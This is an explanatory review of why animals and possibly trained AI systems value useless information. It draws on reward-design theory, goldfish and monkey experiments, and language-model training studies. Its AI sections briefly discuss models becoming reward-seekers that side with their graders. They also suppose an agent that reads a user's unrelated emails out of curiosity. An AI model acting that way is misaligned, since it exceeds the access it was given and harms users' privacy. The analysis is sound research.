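If the brain adds a bonus for information to the value of juice or water, something must set the size of that bonus. The standard theory of learning cannot determine it, as Niv and Chan pointed out, but natural selection could. Animals that liked to know what was coming may have left more offspring than animals that cared only about food, even if they sometimes gave up rewards for information they could not use.

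Computer scientists developed a precise version of this idea while studying which goals a designer should give to an artificial agent.

### The optimal reward problem

Designers usually reward a learning agent for exactly what they want from it, such as winning a game. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) separates the true objective from the internal reward. The true objective is the final measure of success, such as a designer's score or an animal's reproductive success. The internal reward is what the agent learns from during its life. Animals learn from things like sweetness, which has tended to go with surviving and reproducing, and pain, which has tended to go with failing to, rather than from their number of descendants, most of whom they never meet.

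The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that makes a particular agent do best on the true objective:

r* = arg max_r E_e E_h [ F(h) ]

Here *r* is any internal reward the agent could have, and *e* is an environment picked at random from those it might face. The history *h* is everything the agent observes and does during its life in that environment while it learns from *r*. The true objective *F* gives the history a score, each E takes an average, and "arg max" picks the *r* with the highest result. In words, the best internal reward is the one that gives this agent, when it learns from that reward, the highest average score across all the environments it might face.

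To solve the problem, evolution or a designer searches over many lives for a good reward, and within each life the agent searches for behaviour that earns it. Singh and colleagues expect the reward to reflect what all the environments have in common, and learning to handle the details of each one. For example, a taste for food is useful everywhere, but each animal has to learn where the food is.

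The possible reward functions include one that rewards the agent directly for the true objective, so the best reward function does at least as well as that one by definition. On this view, a taste for information is no stranger than a taste for food, since eating does not itself produce offspring either. Singh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of motive differ only in how directly they lead to reproductive success.

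### Why only a limited agent needs one

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjecture that an agent with unlimited knowledge and computing power would not benefit from an internal reward that differs from its true objective. Such an agent could work out which behaviour scores highest on the true objective and do that, so a different reward could not improve its behaviour and might make it worse.

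In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) make a similar argument about people. They ask why evolution would give people motives that look dysfunctional. They argue that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about their number of descendants, but people who lack that understanding benefit from valuing intermediate steps such as eating and sex for their own sake.

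Suppose an agent can plan only three steps ahead and the nearest food is five steps away. Every action then looks equally good to it, so it wanders at random. It would do better with an internal reward for something closer that usually leads to food.

Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird that could not see a worm until it reached it. The bird found almost no worms when eating was its only reward, but it ate about 65 per cent as many as an ideal forager when it was also rewarded for doing things it had not done recently. When the bird could see the worms but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, the extra reward helped most if it could plan an intermediate number of steps. The reward made no difference if the bird could not plan at all or could plan the eight steps needed to reach any worm.

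These results support the general principle, but the birds could use what they found out, so the results do not show whether a limited agent should also want information it cannot use.

### A toy case

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the preference could be useful. Suppose an animal often has the chance to give up 0.1 units of food to learn what is coming. Half the time, it can act on the information and gains 1 unit. The other half of the time, the information is useless, and the animal cannot tell beforehand which case it is in.

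| What the animal does | Average gain in the wild | Average gain in a laboratory where information is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Never buys | 0 | 0 |
| Always buys | 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Buys only when the news is useful | 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 | 0 |

In the wild, an animal that always seeks information does nearly as well as one that can tell perfectly when the information is useful. Telling the two cases apart gains only 0.05 per encounter, so natural selection would not favour that ability if the extra brain tissue used up more than that. In the laboratory, the animal that always seeks information loses 0.1 every time.

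An internal reward for information helps only an animal that has some limit beyond being unable to tell the encounters apart. An animal that could work out the average gain from buying, 0.4, would buy information purely to get more food. But another animal might, for example, be unable to connect the purchase with a benefit that comes much later. If food were its only reward, it would notice the cost but not the benefit, and would never buy. Any internal reward above 0.1 for information would make it buy.

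These two animals would behave alike in the wild but differently in the laboratory. The one that seeks information to get food should eventually notice that it never helps there and stop giving anything up for it, while the one with the bonus would continue.

The toy case also shows what would determine the size of the bonus. If the amount the animal had to give up for information varied between encounters, the best bonus would be 0.5, the information's average value, because the animal would then seek information whenever that value exceeded what it had to give up. If the information were useful in fewer than one encounter in ten, its average value would be below 0.1, and an animal that always gave up 0.1 for it would do worse than one that never did.

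### Paying when it never helps

An animal with a built-in bonus for information should keep giving up other rewards to get it, no matter how long the information proves useless. Monkeys in the 2024 study still did this after thousands of choices, and Bennett's card players did not lose interest either.

Designers sometimes give agents "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues note that the effect of these rewards disappears as the agent learns. A desire for useless information that survives thousands of trials therefore cannot be a shaping reward.

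Singh and colleagues also simulated an agent that benefited from behavior that was useless for the first half of its life. The agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small grid with two boxes, which contained no food for the first 10,000. The experimenters tried 54,000 internal rewards. The best one made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was opening, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When food appeared in the second half, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. The agent would have seemed irrational to someone who watched only the first half. Animals in the standard task may be in a similar position, except that the information never becomes useful.

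Persistence is only weak support for the account, though, because the rival explanations predict it too. After many trials, a good-news cue still comes before food, and a pleasant wait is still as pleasant as it was at first.

### Paying more when information looks useful

If the size of the bonus reflects how useful information usually is, animals should give up more for information when there are signs that it will be useful. Suppose that such a sign appears in half of the encounters in the toy case, and that information is useful 80 per cent of the time with the sign and 20 per cent without it. If getting the information means giving up 0.3, an animal that always seeks it gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average. An animal that seeks it only when the sign is present gains ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25. The best internal reward would therefore be larger when the sign is present.

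Uncertainty is an obvious sign that information could be useful, since being told what they already know cannot change what anyone does. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2024) found that people and monkeys gave up more reward for information when the outcome was more uncertain.

They also judged uncertainty roughly as they should if they could use the information. They valued information more for offers like stacks of 2, 2, 10 and 10 coins than for offers like stacks of 2, 6, 6 and 10. Suppose that anyone who learned the result early could exchange it for six coins. They would exchange a 2 for a 6 half the time with the first offer, for an average gain of 2 coins, and a quarter of the time with the second, for an average gain of 1 coin. Information about the first offer would therefore be worth twice as much, although it contains fewer bits.

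Early news is also more useful because it leaves more time to act. The monkeys in the 2024 study valued a cue more when it came well before they would have learned the outcome anyway. Mice lost interest in information when the wait was only a few seconds, and starlings almost never chose the informative key when its colours appeared just before the food. These findings fit the account, but most also fit savouring or a dislike of uncertainty. For the mice, Columbia's Zuckerman Institute also mentions that evolution may have hardwired the value of knowledge.

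Some results do not fit this explanation so well, such as people paying for news about offers whose outcome was certain. One could argue that confirmation is often worth having because nothing is quite certain in the wild, but that argument could explain almost any purchase of information.

The way animals treat bad news is a bigger problem. An animal waiting for food would keep waiting if it heard good news, so only bad news would change what it does. A reward that reflected usefulness should therefore make bad news attractive here, but pigeons will hardly work for a bad-news cue on its own. Charpentier and her colleagues even found that some people would pay not to hear about likely losses.

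One could defend a liking for good-news cues as a simple substitute for a liking for useful information. An animal that chooses an option for its good-news cue also gets the bad news whenever there is any, and can act on it. This is plausible for pigeons, but it does not explain why people would pay to stay ignorant, which seems to require something like dread as well.

### How high the price should go

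In the toy case, an animal should never give up more for information than it is worth on average. Most mammals in these experiments seem to have a limit like this. Rats, for example, gave up a fifth of their food but refused to give up three-fifths.

Starlings gave up far more food. They still mostly chose the informative key when it gave them only a tenth as much as the other one. For this to be worthwhile, such information would have to increase the food they get in the wild tenfold. A modest general bonus for information cannot explain this choice. The foraging argument can, because it implies that a chase the bird can abandon at once is equally good whatever its odds of success. But that explains a rule about chases, not a general preference for information.

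Simulations suggest that a preference for information need not reduce a forager's reward by much. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, compared reward-seeking with information-seeking strategies in a foraging task with changing conditions. The reward-seeking strategies earned slightly more on average, according to the version published in April 2026, but the information-seeking ones gave steadier results.

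The small loss would be expected under Sorg's conjecture, since each strategy was the best possible for its own goal and neither had a limitation to overcome. But an animal that starves after one bad week may be better off with a steady supply of food than with a slightly higher average. In that case, the true objective is survival, and a taste for information might be a reasonable way to pursue it. As in the other simulations, the forager could use the information.

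### Goldfish

If the bonus depends on how useful information was to a species' ancestors, it should be small or absent in species that could rarely act on advance information, which may include goldfish. Ajuwon and colleagues tested goldfish because these fish learn from rewards much as birds and mammals do, although their brains are organised very differently.

Eight fish did two sessions of 24 trials a day for 45 days. After the initial forced trials, each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days without coming to prefer either side of the tank. On trials with only one side available, the fish were slower on average to swim to the informative side, which usually means an animal likes an option less. Both sides gave the same amount of food, so the fish were not avoiding information to get more food.

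The fish had learned what the coloured circles meant. Overhead camera footage of the five-second wait showed that they stayed near the food dispenser when a pellet was certain or possible, and swam away when the circle meant that none was coming. Ajuwon and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely the fish roamed, with higher values when a fish spread its time over more of the tank. Entropy was 0.30 when a pellet was certain, 0.42 after the uninformative circles and 1.30 when no pellet was coming.

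For five more days, the fish chose directly between circles. They picked the bad-news circle over an uninformative one only 17 per cent of the time, so they could express a preference by swimming to one side. But they picked the good-news circle over an uninformative one 46 per cent of the time, although it signalled twice as much food. Starlings preferred the good-news colour in a similar test. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest that goldfish may find a medium chance of food about as attractive as a certainty.

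That would help to explain why the fish did not prefer the informative side. If the good-news circle was no more attractive than an uninformative one, the informative side had nothing extra to offset the bad news. If the appeal of the circles simply adds up, the fish should even have avoided that side. They approached it more slowly, which suggests avoidance, but their choices did not show it.

The experiment has other limits. A five-second wait is long enough for monkeys to show a preference, but it may be too short for goldfish. The experimenters kept the wait below the ten seconds often used with rats and birds because they worried freely swimming fish would lose interest. Eight fish may be too few to reveal a weak preference. People have bred goldfish in captivity for generations, which may have changed their behaviour, and one species of bony fish cannot represent the tens of thousands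 of others.

Ajuwon and colleagues suggest two reasons why goldfish might really lack the preference. The fish may be insensitive to reductions in uncertainty, or early news may be of little use to them. Goldfish belong to the carp family, which feeds mostly by suction and scavenging, so they may seldom have a chase to abandon when the news is bad. Seeking information also takes time and energy and can expose an animal to predators. If goldfish have little need to solve new problems, these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits.

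This fits the idea that the preference is a useful internal reward, but several other results would fit it too. Sorg's simulated bird gained nothing from the extra reward when it could not plan, so a fish might lack the preference because it is too limited to benefit from information, rather than because information is useless where it lives. Pigeons have one of the strongest preferences of any species, although they eat seeds and don't need to chase their food. In a better test, researchers would first write down which fish should want early information, then compare fish that chase their prey, such as pike, with fish that do not.

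### Measuring how well the preferences would work

Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, start with the values that people and animals actually place on information and ask how useful those values would be in natural surroundings. Singh and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with an agent and its environments and searching for the best reward.

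One paper considers several theories of why information has value when it cannot be used. It treats each theory as a claim that this value estimates how much the information would help an animal solve some basic computational problem. The paper found that the values people and animals place on information are very well suited to solving these problems, and that the same values achieve the goals described by several theories at once.

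This would explain why the theories have been hard to tell apart. If the same preferences help with several problems, experiments that measure only those preferences will seem to support every theory. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov therefore worked out new forms of information for which the theories make different predictions. Experimenters could offer these to animals in place of the usual cues.

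They also found that combining the values from different theories improved performance across a range of environments. An animal that wanted information for several reasons could therefore do better than one with a single reason. This is consistent with the mixture of motives experimenters have found in monkeys and people.

Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov provide the most direct support for the view that the preference is useful, because they tested the preference itself rather than a general liking for exploration. But showing that a preference works well does not show that natural selection favoured it for that reason. Other preferences might work equally well, and the result depends on how closely the environments resemble those in which these species evolved.

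### Whether the account could fit anything

Singh and colleagues place what they describe as minimal restrictions on the agent, the rewards, the true objective and the environments, so their theory is very general. This helps someone designing an artificial agent. But it also makes the theory too easy to fit to a preference that researchers already know about and want to explain.

In the toy case, information was useful in half of the encounters, and an animal with the bonus did well. If it were useful in only one encounter in twenty, always getting the information would lose 0.05 per encounter, and the best internal reward would have no bonus. The same theory can therefore explain starlings by assuming the first frequency and goldfish by assuming the second. Both frequencies are invented, and watching the animals would not reveal either one.

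A modeller also chooses which rewards to include in the search. In the simulation with boxes, the rewards could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open, so the search could find a reward for opening boxes but not one for resting in a corner. Similarly, a search that includes a bonus for reducing uncertainty but no bonus for good news cannot show which is better. A useful search would have to include both, along with savouring, and compare them.

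Researchers could make the account much easier to test by measuring the animal's environment and mental limits before running choice experiments. Field studies could show how often a species' prey escapes, how long a chase lasts and how early the predator can tell that the chase will fail. Separate experiments could measure the animal's memory and how far ahead it plans. The theory would then predict how much the animal will give up for information, and how that amount should change with the odds of a reward and the length of the wait.

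### An evolved reward or a learned one

An animal could also learn to value information during its own life. Young animals that find things out usually get more food, so information could become attractive in the same way as a click that comes before a meal. *Metacognition of curiosity* (2023) says that people may acquire the desire "phylogenetically or developmentally", that is, through evolution or as they grow up. Either origin would produce the same choices in the standard task.

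The optimal reward problem is about rewards an animal has from birth. Singh and colleagues argue that a liking for exploration is one of these, partly because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. A learned liking also tends to fade when its object no longer leads to food, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal.

The evidence about early news is weaker. In the standard task, the good-news cue continues to come before food, so there is no reason to expect a learned liking for it to fade. A learned liking for information in general could also persist, even after months of useless cues, because a monkey still uses information for the rest of the day.

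Laboratory mice and rats give some reason to think the preference is partly inherited. They prefer early news about food even when they have been raised in cages with food always available, and so have had few chances to learn that such news is useful. This evidence is only suggestive, because even a cage contains useful signals, such as the sound of someone bringing food. Very young animals would provide a better test. Domestic chicks can peck for food soon after hatching, so experimenters could control nearly everything they learned about signals before giving them a choice. The task would have to be much quicker to learn than the one that took mice five to eight weeks.

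The theory gives a reason to expect both built-in and learned likings for early news. Natural selection can build in the liking if early news is useful almost everywhere, but an animal does better to learn how useful it is if that varies from place to place. A built-in liking that experience could strengthen or weaken would suit an animal that faces both situations, though it would be harder to detect in an experiment.

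### People plan well and still pay

Bennett's card players knew that the result was already fixed and that nothing they saw could change it, so they did not need to plan far ahead to see that the information was useless. If a taste for information makes up for poor planning, people should give up less for it than monkeys do, because people plan better. In the 2024 study, though, people and the example monkey gave up about the same share of an average offer. Comparing cents with juice is rough, but there is no sign here that better planners give up less.

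A defender can reply that knowing a reward is useless does not make it less rewarding. People enjoy artificial sweeteners even when they know the sweeteners contain almost no energy. If the common ancestors of people and monkeys evolved a liking for information, people may have kept it as they became better at planning. People also remain bad at predicting which facts will be useful years later, so the liking may still help them outside the laboratory.

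This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the account harder to test. If the value placed on information reflects the limits of distant ancestors, comparing good and bad planners today will reveal little about whether the preference began as a remedy for poor planning.

Another possibility is that wanting information has nothing to do with limits. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, describe a theory called active inference, in which agents choose whatever they expect to lead to the least surprising observations. Observations that the agent prefers count as unsurprising, so it still pursues rewards. But the value of a plan also includes the information it should provide, of which there are two kinds:

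value of a plan = expected reward + information about the current situation + information about how the world works

A bird that flies to a high perch to look for prey is seeking information about its current situation, while an animal that tries an unfamiliar food to find out what it tastes like is learning how the world works. In the standard task, the animal knows the odds, so it has little left to learn about how the task works. But it does not know whether a reward is coming on this trial, and it can find out only by choosing the informative option. An agent of this kind should therefore choose that option, however well it can plan.

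This easily explains why people who understand the task still pay for the information. However, Schwartenbeck and colleagues assume that the agent values information, so their theory does not explain why animals would evolve to give up food for it. In its simplest form, the theory also measures information by how much it reduces entropy, whereas people and monkeys in the 2024 study cared more about how far apart the possible rewards were. That is closer to what one would expect if the desire for information evolved because it helped animals get more food.

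## Whether trained AI systems come to value information for itself

Researchers can train an artificial agent many times and change how often information is useful to it, but they cannot rerun the evolution of starlings with different prey. Many artificial agents learn by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when reward follows it. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on what the agent has seen so far.

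An agent could come to value information for itself in at least four ways. Its designers could add a bonus for information to its reward. An automatic search over possible rewards could select such a bonus because it improves the agent's performance. Training could give the agent a habit of finding things out because this usually helped, and the habit could persist where it doesn't help. A language model, which first learns to predict text that people wrote, could copy the writers' curiosity.

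The automatic search, which is the method of the optimal reward problem, is the closest match to natural selection. The habit is more like something an animal learns during its life. An important difference is that animals keep the reward system evolution gave them. Even after thousands of trials, a monkey's dopamine neurons can still respond when it sees an informative target, and the monkey can still learn from that response. Ordinary training changes an AI system's policy directly, using a reward that a separate program calculates. Unless the agent goes on learning, that reward stops when training does, including any bonus that designers wrote in.

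A trained model could give up points for useless information even though nothing inside it rewards it for doing so. For such a model, "valuing information for itself" can only mean a stable tendency, across many different situations, to give up something for information it cannot use.

### Bonuses that designers write in

Designers add bonuses for exploration because the true reward can be so rare that an agent never finds it. Early versions rewarded observations the agent had failed to predict. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "noisy TV problem", in which an agent can keep watching random noise because it never stops being surprising. Later designers rewarded improvements in prediction instead.

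Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that many bonuses share the problem. They imagine a machine with a display and an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off from then on. It can instead play, which keeps the display producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. If the alarm rings, the agent hears it in either case. Inspecting is the better way to learn, because an agent that inspects could generate the random digits itself, while an agent that plays can never be sure that a silent alarm will stay silent.

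Viteri and colleagues worked out the best policy under each bonus mathematically, so their results do not depend on how well an agent learns. Bonuses for surprising observations and for influence over what happens next always favour playing. A bonus for rarely seen observations does too, if the agent collects it for at least 64 steps. A bonus for the total change in the agent's beliefs works better, because it always favours the more informative policy if there are finitely many possibilities and the agent doesn't discount later gains.

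The same kind of arithmetic shows that most of these bonuses would not produce the animals' preference. In the goldfish task, each side of the tank shows one of two equally likely circles, and a pellet follows half the time. An agent that knows the task well would collect these amounts:

| What the bonus rewards | Informative side | Uninformative side |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising observations | 1 bit (the circle) | 2 bits (the circle, then the pellet) |
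| Learning how the task works | 0 | 0 |
| Learning whether this pellet is coming | 1 bit, at the circle | 1 bit, five seconds later |

An agent rewarded for surprise would choose the uninformative side, because it would be surprised twice there. An agent rewarded for learning how things work would soon have no preference between the two sides. Only the last bonus favours the informative side, and only if the agent prefers to receive it sooner. Designers could build an agent that gives up reward for early news, as monkeys do, but the other "curiosity" bonuses would not produce that behaviour.

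### Rewards found by a search

Singh and colleagues had to try their 54,000 internal rewards one by one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe how later methods avoided this in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh represented the internal reward as a neural network and adjusted it in small steps that improved the agent's score on the true objective. In a 2020 paper, Zheng and other colleagues asked what learned intrinsic rewards can capture.

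Wang and colleagues' own method gives a weight to each of several events and adjusts the weights so that an agent learning from them earns more of the true reward. One test used a five-by-five grid with an apple and some poison, where the true reward arrived ten steps after the agent ate. The method generally learned faster than competing methods because it could reward the agent at the moment of eating.

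This shows that a search can find a useful internal reward, but this one couldn't have found a preference for information. The events in the grids were things like eating, drinking and fighting a monster, and they didn't include getting information. A similar search that included bonuses for early news, good news and reduced uncertainty would come closest to simulating how animals might have evolved their preference. Researchers could set how often the news was useful, run the search, and then confine the agent to a task where the news was useless.

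### How a useful habit spreads

Language models learn in a different way. After learning to predict text, they usually go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as solving problems or searching for answers. No separate reward for information is needed for information-seeking to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

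change in how common a trait is = Cov(ω, s)

For each possible response, *s* is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance of *s* and ω, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose a model looks something up in half of its attempts, and one step makes those attempts 10 per cent more likely and the others 10 per cent less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the model now looks things up in 55 per cent of its attempts. The result is the same whether looking things up earned the reward or only occurred alongside whatever did.

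Soubki and colleagues' main experiment shows that a habit can become indiscriminate. They trained copies of a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options, and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint suggesting an answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the copy. After 1,600 questions, the copies whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong.

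This is the closest evidence so far that a habit of using information can outlast its usefulness. But the model was given its hints, so the experiment doesn't show that it would seek them out, let alone give anything up for them. The test questions also looked just like the training questions, and the model could have detected a wrong hint only by doing the sum. Because it was so bad at arithmetic, it may have done better in training by relying on a hint that was right half the time. In that respect it resembles the limited animal in the toy case, which could not tell when information would be useful.

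The toy case also suggests that a system would learn the habit of buying information before it learned to tell when information was useful. The habit of always buying information gained eight times as much food as the ability to tell when it was useful added on top of that. If training rewards followed the same pattern, they would reinforce the habit much more strongly than the ability to restrain it.

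Reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict which behaviours will spread during this training, from how common each one is beforehand and how much better it scores than the alternatives. The method predicts changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the behaviour occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a behaviour has a steady advantage that adds 0.05 to its log-odds with each batch of training. If it starts in 1 per cent of attempts, it reaches half of them after about 92 batches. If it starts in 0.01 per cent, it takes only twice as long, about 184 batches. A model that picked up only a trace of curiosity from human text could therefore become very curious if training rewarded curiosity, and would lose that trace if searching for information only lowered its score.

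### Varied tasks, partial views and short memories

A habit should spread more easily when it helps with many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

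*Physics of RL*, a blog post, has a toy model of why this could happen. In each environment, an AI system can improve either by learning a local skill that is useful only there or by reasoning about how to get reward, which is useful elsewhere too. Adding environments reinforces the reasoning about reward but does little for any one local skill. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more environments it needs to become dominant. The model assumes that the reasoning starts with an advantage and transfers well, and the post includes a warning against taking the details too seriously.

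Finding things out before acting is also useful in many environments, so the same pressure might favour it. This inference from work on reward-seeking is uncertain for two reasons. Varied training also includes many tasks where looking things up wastes time, so the strategy that transfers best may be to look only when the answer could change what to do. Results about reward-seeking also do not always carry over from one model to another. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported signs that reinforcement learning makes a model side with its grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

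Agents that see only part of their surroundings have more reason to seek information, and they do so without any bonus for it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to survive in simulated arenas where they had to find patches of food and remember the patches' locations. The agents used recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step. They developed structured ways of exploring and a memory for patches, and seemed to plan ahead, much as foraging insects and rodents do. But this exploration could help them find food. The laboratory experiments with animals were informative because they created situations where knowing more was useless, and this study did not test the agents in such a situation.

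### Why the habit might fade

A capable model may work out that the information is useless, or an experimenter can tell it so and it can check the arithmetic. Bennett's card players also knew the information was useless and still paid for it. But an explanation may not affect a person's reward system, whereas an instruction to a language model becomes part of the input that determines what it does next. This is a reason to expect capable models to seek useless information less than equally well-informed people do. However, a habit can override evidence in the question itself, at least in a weak model, as it did in Soubki's.

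Training can also make models search less often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three ways of rewarding small models that answer questions with the help of a search tool. Two used F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one, and the third rewarded only exact matches. All three raised accuracy well above the model's 9.2 per cent without training, and the best run reached 35.2 per cent. The models trained with the F1 rewards made fewer and fewer tool calls as their reward rose, while those trained with the exact-match reward kept making many.

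So the amount of searching that survives training can depend on a scoring detail unrelated to curiosity. It can also rise and fall within a single run. *SciLENS* (2026) describes a research agent that started with about 48 tool calls per task, cut back early in training, expanded its searches, and then cut back again as it became more efficient. Neither experiment separated useful searches from useless ones, so the small models may have dropped pointless searches or learned to find the answer in one search instead of three.

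### Whether models copy human curiosity

If language models picked up curiosity from human text, they should explore somewhat as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models, each of which played the same game 50 times. Players chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its two or four ingredients in order. After 144 turns, they took a surprise test on all six recipes. People were not paid to learn the recipes, so anything they learned beyond the recipe for their favourite potion was largely for its own sake.

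People brewed the right potion on 40 per cent of turns and scored 64 per cent on those potions in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse in the test, because they tended to repeat a potion they had already worked out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, rotated through the potions much as people did and got nearly everything right in the test.

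Molinaro and colleagues then told two of the models to act like the human participants, which had little effect. They also tested Centaur, a model that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. It also chose its goals differently from people, switching potions more often than they did, whereas most of the other models switched less often. These results are decent evidence that training on human text does not automatically produce human-like exploration. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, but the conclusions held when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the on-screen version that people had played.

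The experiment doesn't show whether the models wanted information less than people did. A model that keeps brewing the same potion may have assumed that the goal was to brew successfully. The recipes were also useful in the game, so a player could want them without wanting useless knowledge.

Chat assistants' questions are even harder to interpret. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, sorted the questions in four sets of conversations and found that between 17 and 28 per cent were curiosity-oriented, such as asking why something happened or what someone was assuming. Many of the others asked for details of the task or offered to continue. In one of the four sets, people had written the assistant's side. Borah and colleagues sensibly use "curiosity" only for this observable behaviour, since asking a question in a chat takes a model very little computation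 and the answer can help it reply.

### Varied answers are not curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues set a much higher standard. They argue that today's language-model agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically", meaning that the agents produce varied outputs from a system that stays the same. To count as curious, an agent would have to:

- predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions;
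- improve those predictions from what it observes as it goes along;
- choose actions because they should improve the predictions;
- keep the improvement after the original observations have dropped out of its context, the text it can currently take into account.

An agent that is curious in an open-ended way would also have to decide for itself what to investigate.

One objection is that language models improve their predictions as they read more, without any change to their internal settings. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the two conditions about prediction, but reply that the models still don't choose actions in order to learn, and lose what they learned once the text is no longer in their input. They cite work in which agents discovered useful information in their surroundings and then failed to act on it. This matters for any experiment on useless information,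 because a model may collect facts and ignore them without valuing information for itself.

They base their case on the published designs of particular systems. Where the relevant process may be hidden inside a trained network, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. Their test also measures something other than the preference seen in animals. A monkey that gives up water for an early cue learns only about a single drink and gains nothing it can use next time, so it would arguably fail the test. A language model that persistently gave up rewards for useless information would also fail, even though it would be behaving just like the monkey. Their argument therefore rules out varied answers as evidence of curiosity, but doesn't show whether a model would give up rewards for early information.

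### A test with information the model cannot use

A brief search found no experiment in which a language model gives up part of a reward for information it cannot use. Experimenters could adapt the goldfish task fairly easily. The prize could be 100 points, codes of equal length could replace the coloured circles, and an unrelated puzzle could replace the wait. Experimenters would reduce the prize on the informative option, as they do with animals, to measure how much the model would give up for the information.

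A model could appear to prefer information for several simple reasons. Most of the models in the potion game favoured options in particular places on the list, so the experimenter would have to vary the order, and also swap the meanings of the codes partway through. Points might also have little effect on the model's choices, which the experimenter could check by offering 100 points against 90 with no information on either side. If the model often took the 90, then giving up points for information would not show that it preferred information. A better test would have the model give up something it needs, such as some of its limited steps for finishing a real task.

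The experiment also needs a version in which the news is useful. In the bet that wins 10 or loses 6, advance knowledge is worth 3 to a model that can still decline. If the model will pay up to 3 for the news in that case, and nothing once it is committed to the bet, it values the news correctly and only for its use. If it will pay up to 4 when it can decline and 1 when it is committed, it seems to add a bonus of 1 for the information itself. Some trials should have two equally good results, like the two flavours of juice, to separate this bonus from a liking for good news.

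Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out. A language model has probably read about experiments like these, and might pay for useless information because people do. Made-up words and an unfamiliar story would help, but the model might still recognise the structure of the experiment. A stronger control would be to train some copies of a model on tasks where buying information is useful in one case out of twenty, and other copies on tasks where it is useful in half. Researchers would then offer all the copies the same useless information. The copies would all have read the same human text, so if the second group paid more, the difference would have to come from this extra training. If both groups paid the same, imitation would be a better explanation. Testing small agents that had never seen human text could be a further check.

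A difference between the groups could still come from a narrow habit, such as calling a particular search tool. To test for this, the experimenter could offer the news by a route that the model had never used in training. A model with only a habit of calling the tool would have no reason to take the new route, whereas one with a general tendency to seek information should give something up to take it. Amayuelas and colleagues propose another check, which is to disable whatever signal is supposed to produce the preference and see whether the preference disappears. This is easy when the signal is a bonus that designers wrote in, but if it is a habit spread through a trained network, researchers would first have to find it.

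### What such a tendency would affect

The most ordinary consequence would be waste, since an agent that looks up things it cannot use takes longer and costs more to run. Privacy is a more serious concern. A person who gives an agent access to email so that it can book a flight does not expect it to read the rest of the messages, but an agent that values information for itself might do so without any harmful purpose. Borah and colleagues use a separate category for the assistants' questions that probe for personal details.

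The tendency could also be useful, for example in research, where nobody knows beforehand which observations will matter. Developers who penalised every unnecessary search would probably discourage some valuable ones too. They could instead restrict which files and accounts an agent can open, which protects privacy regardless of why the agent searches.
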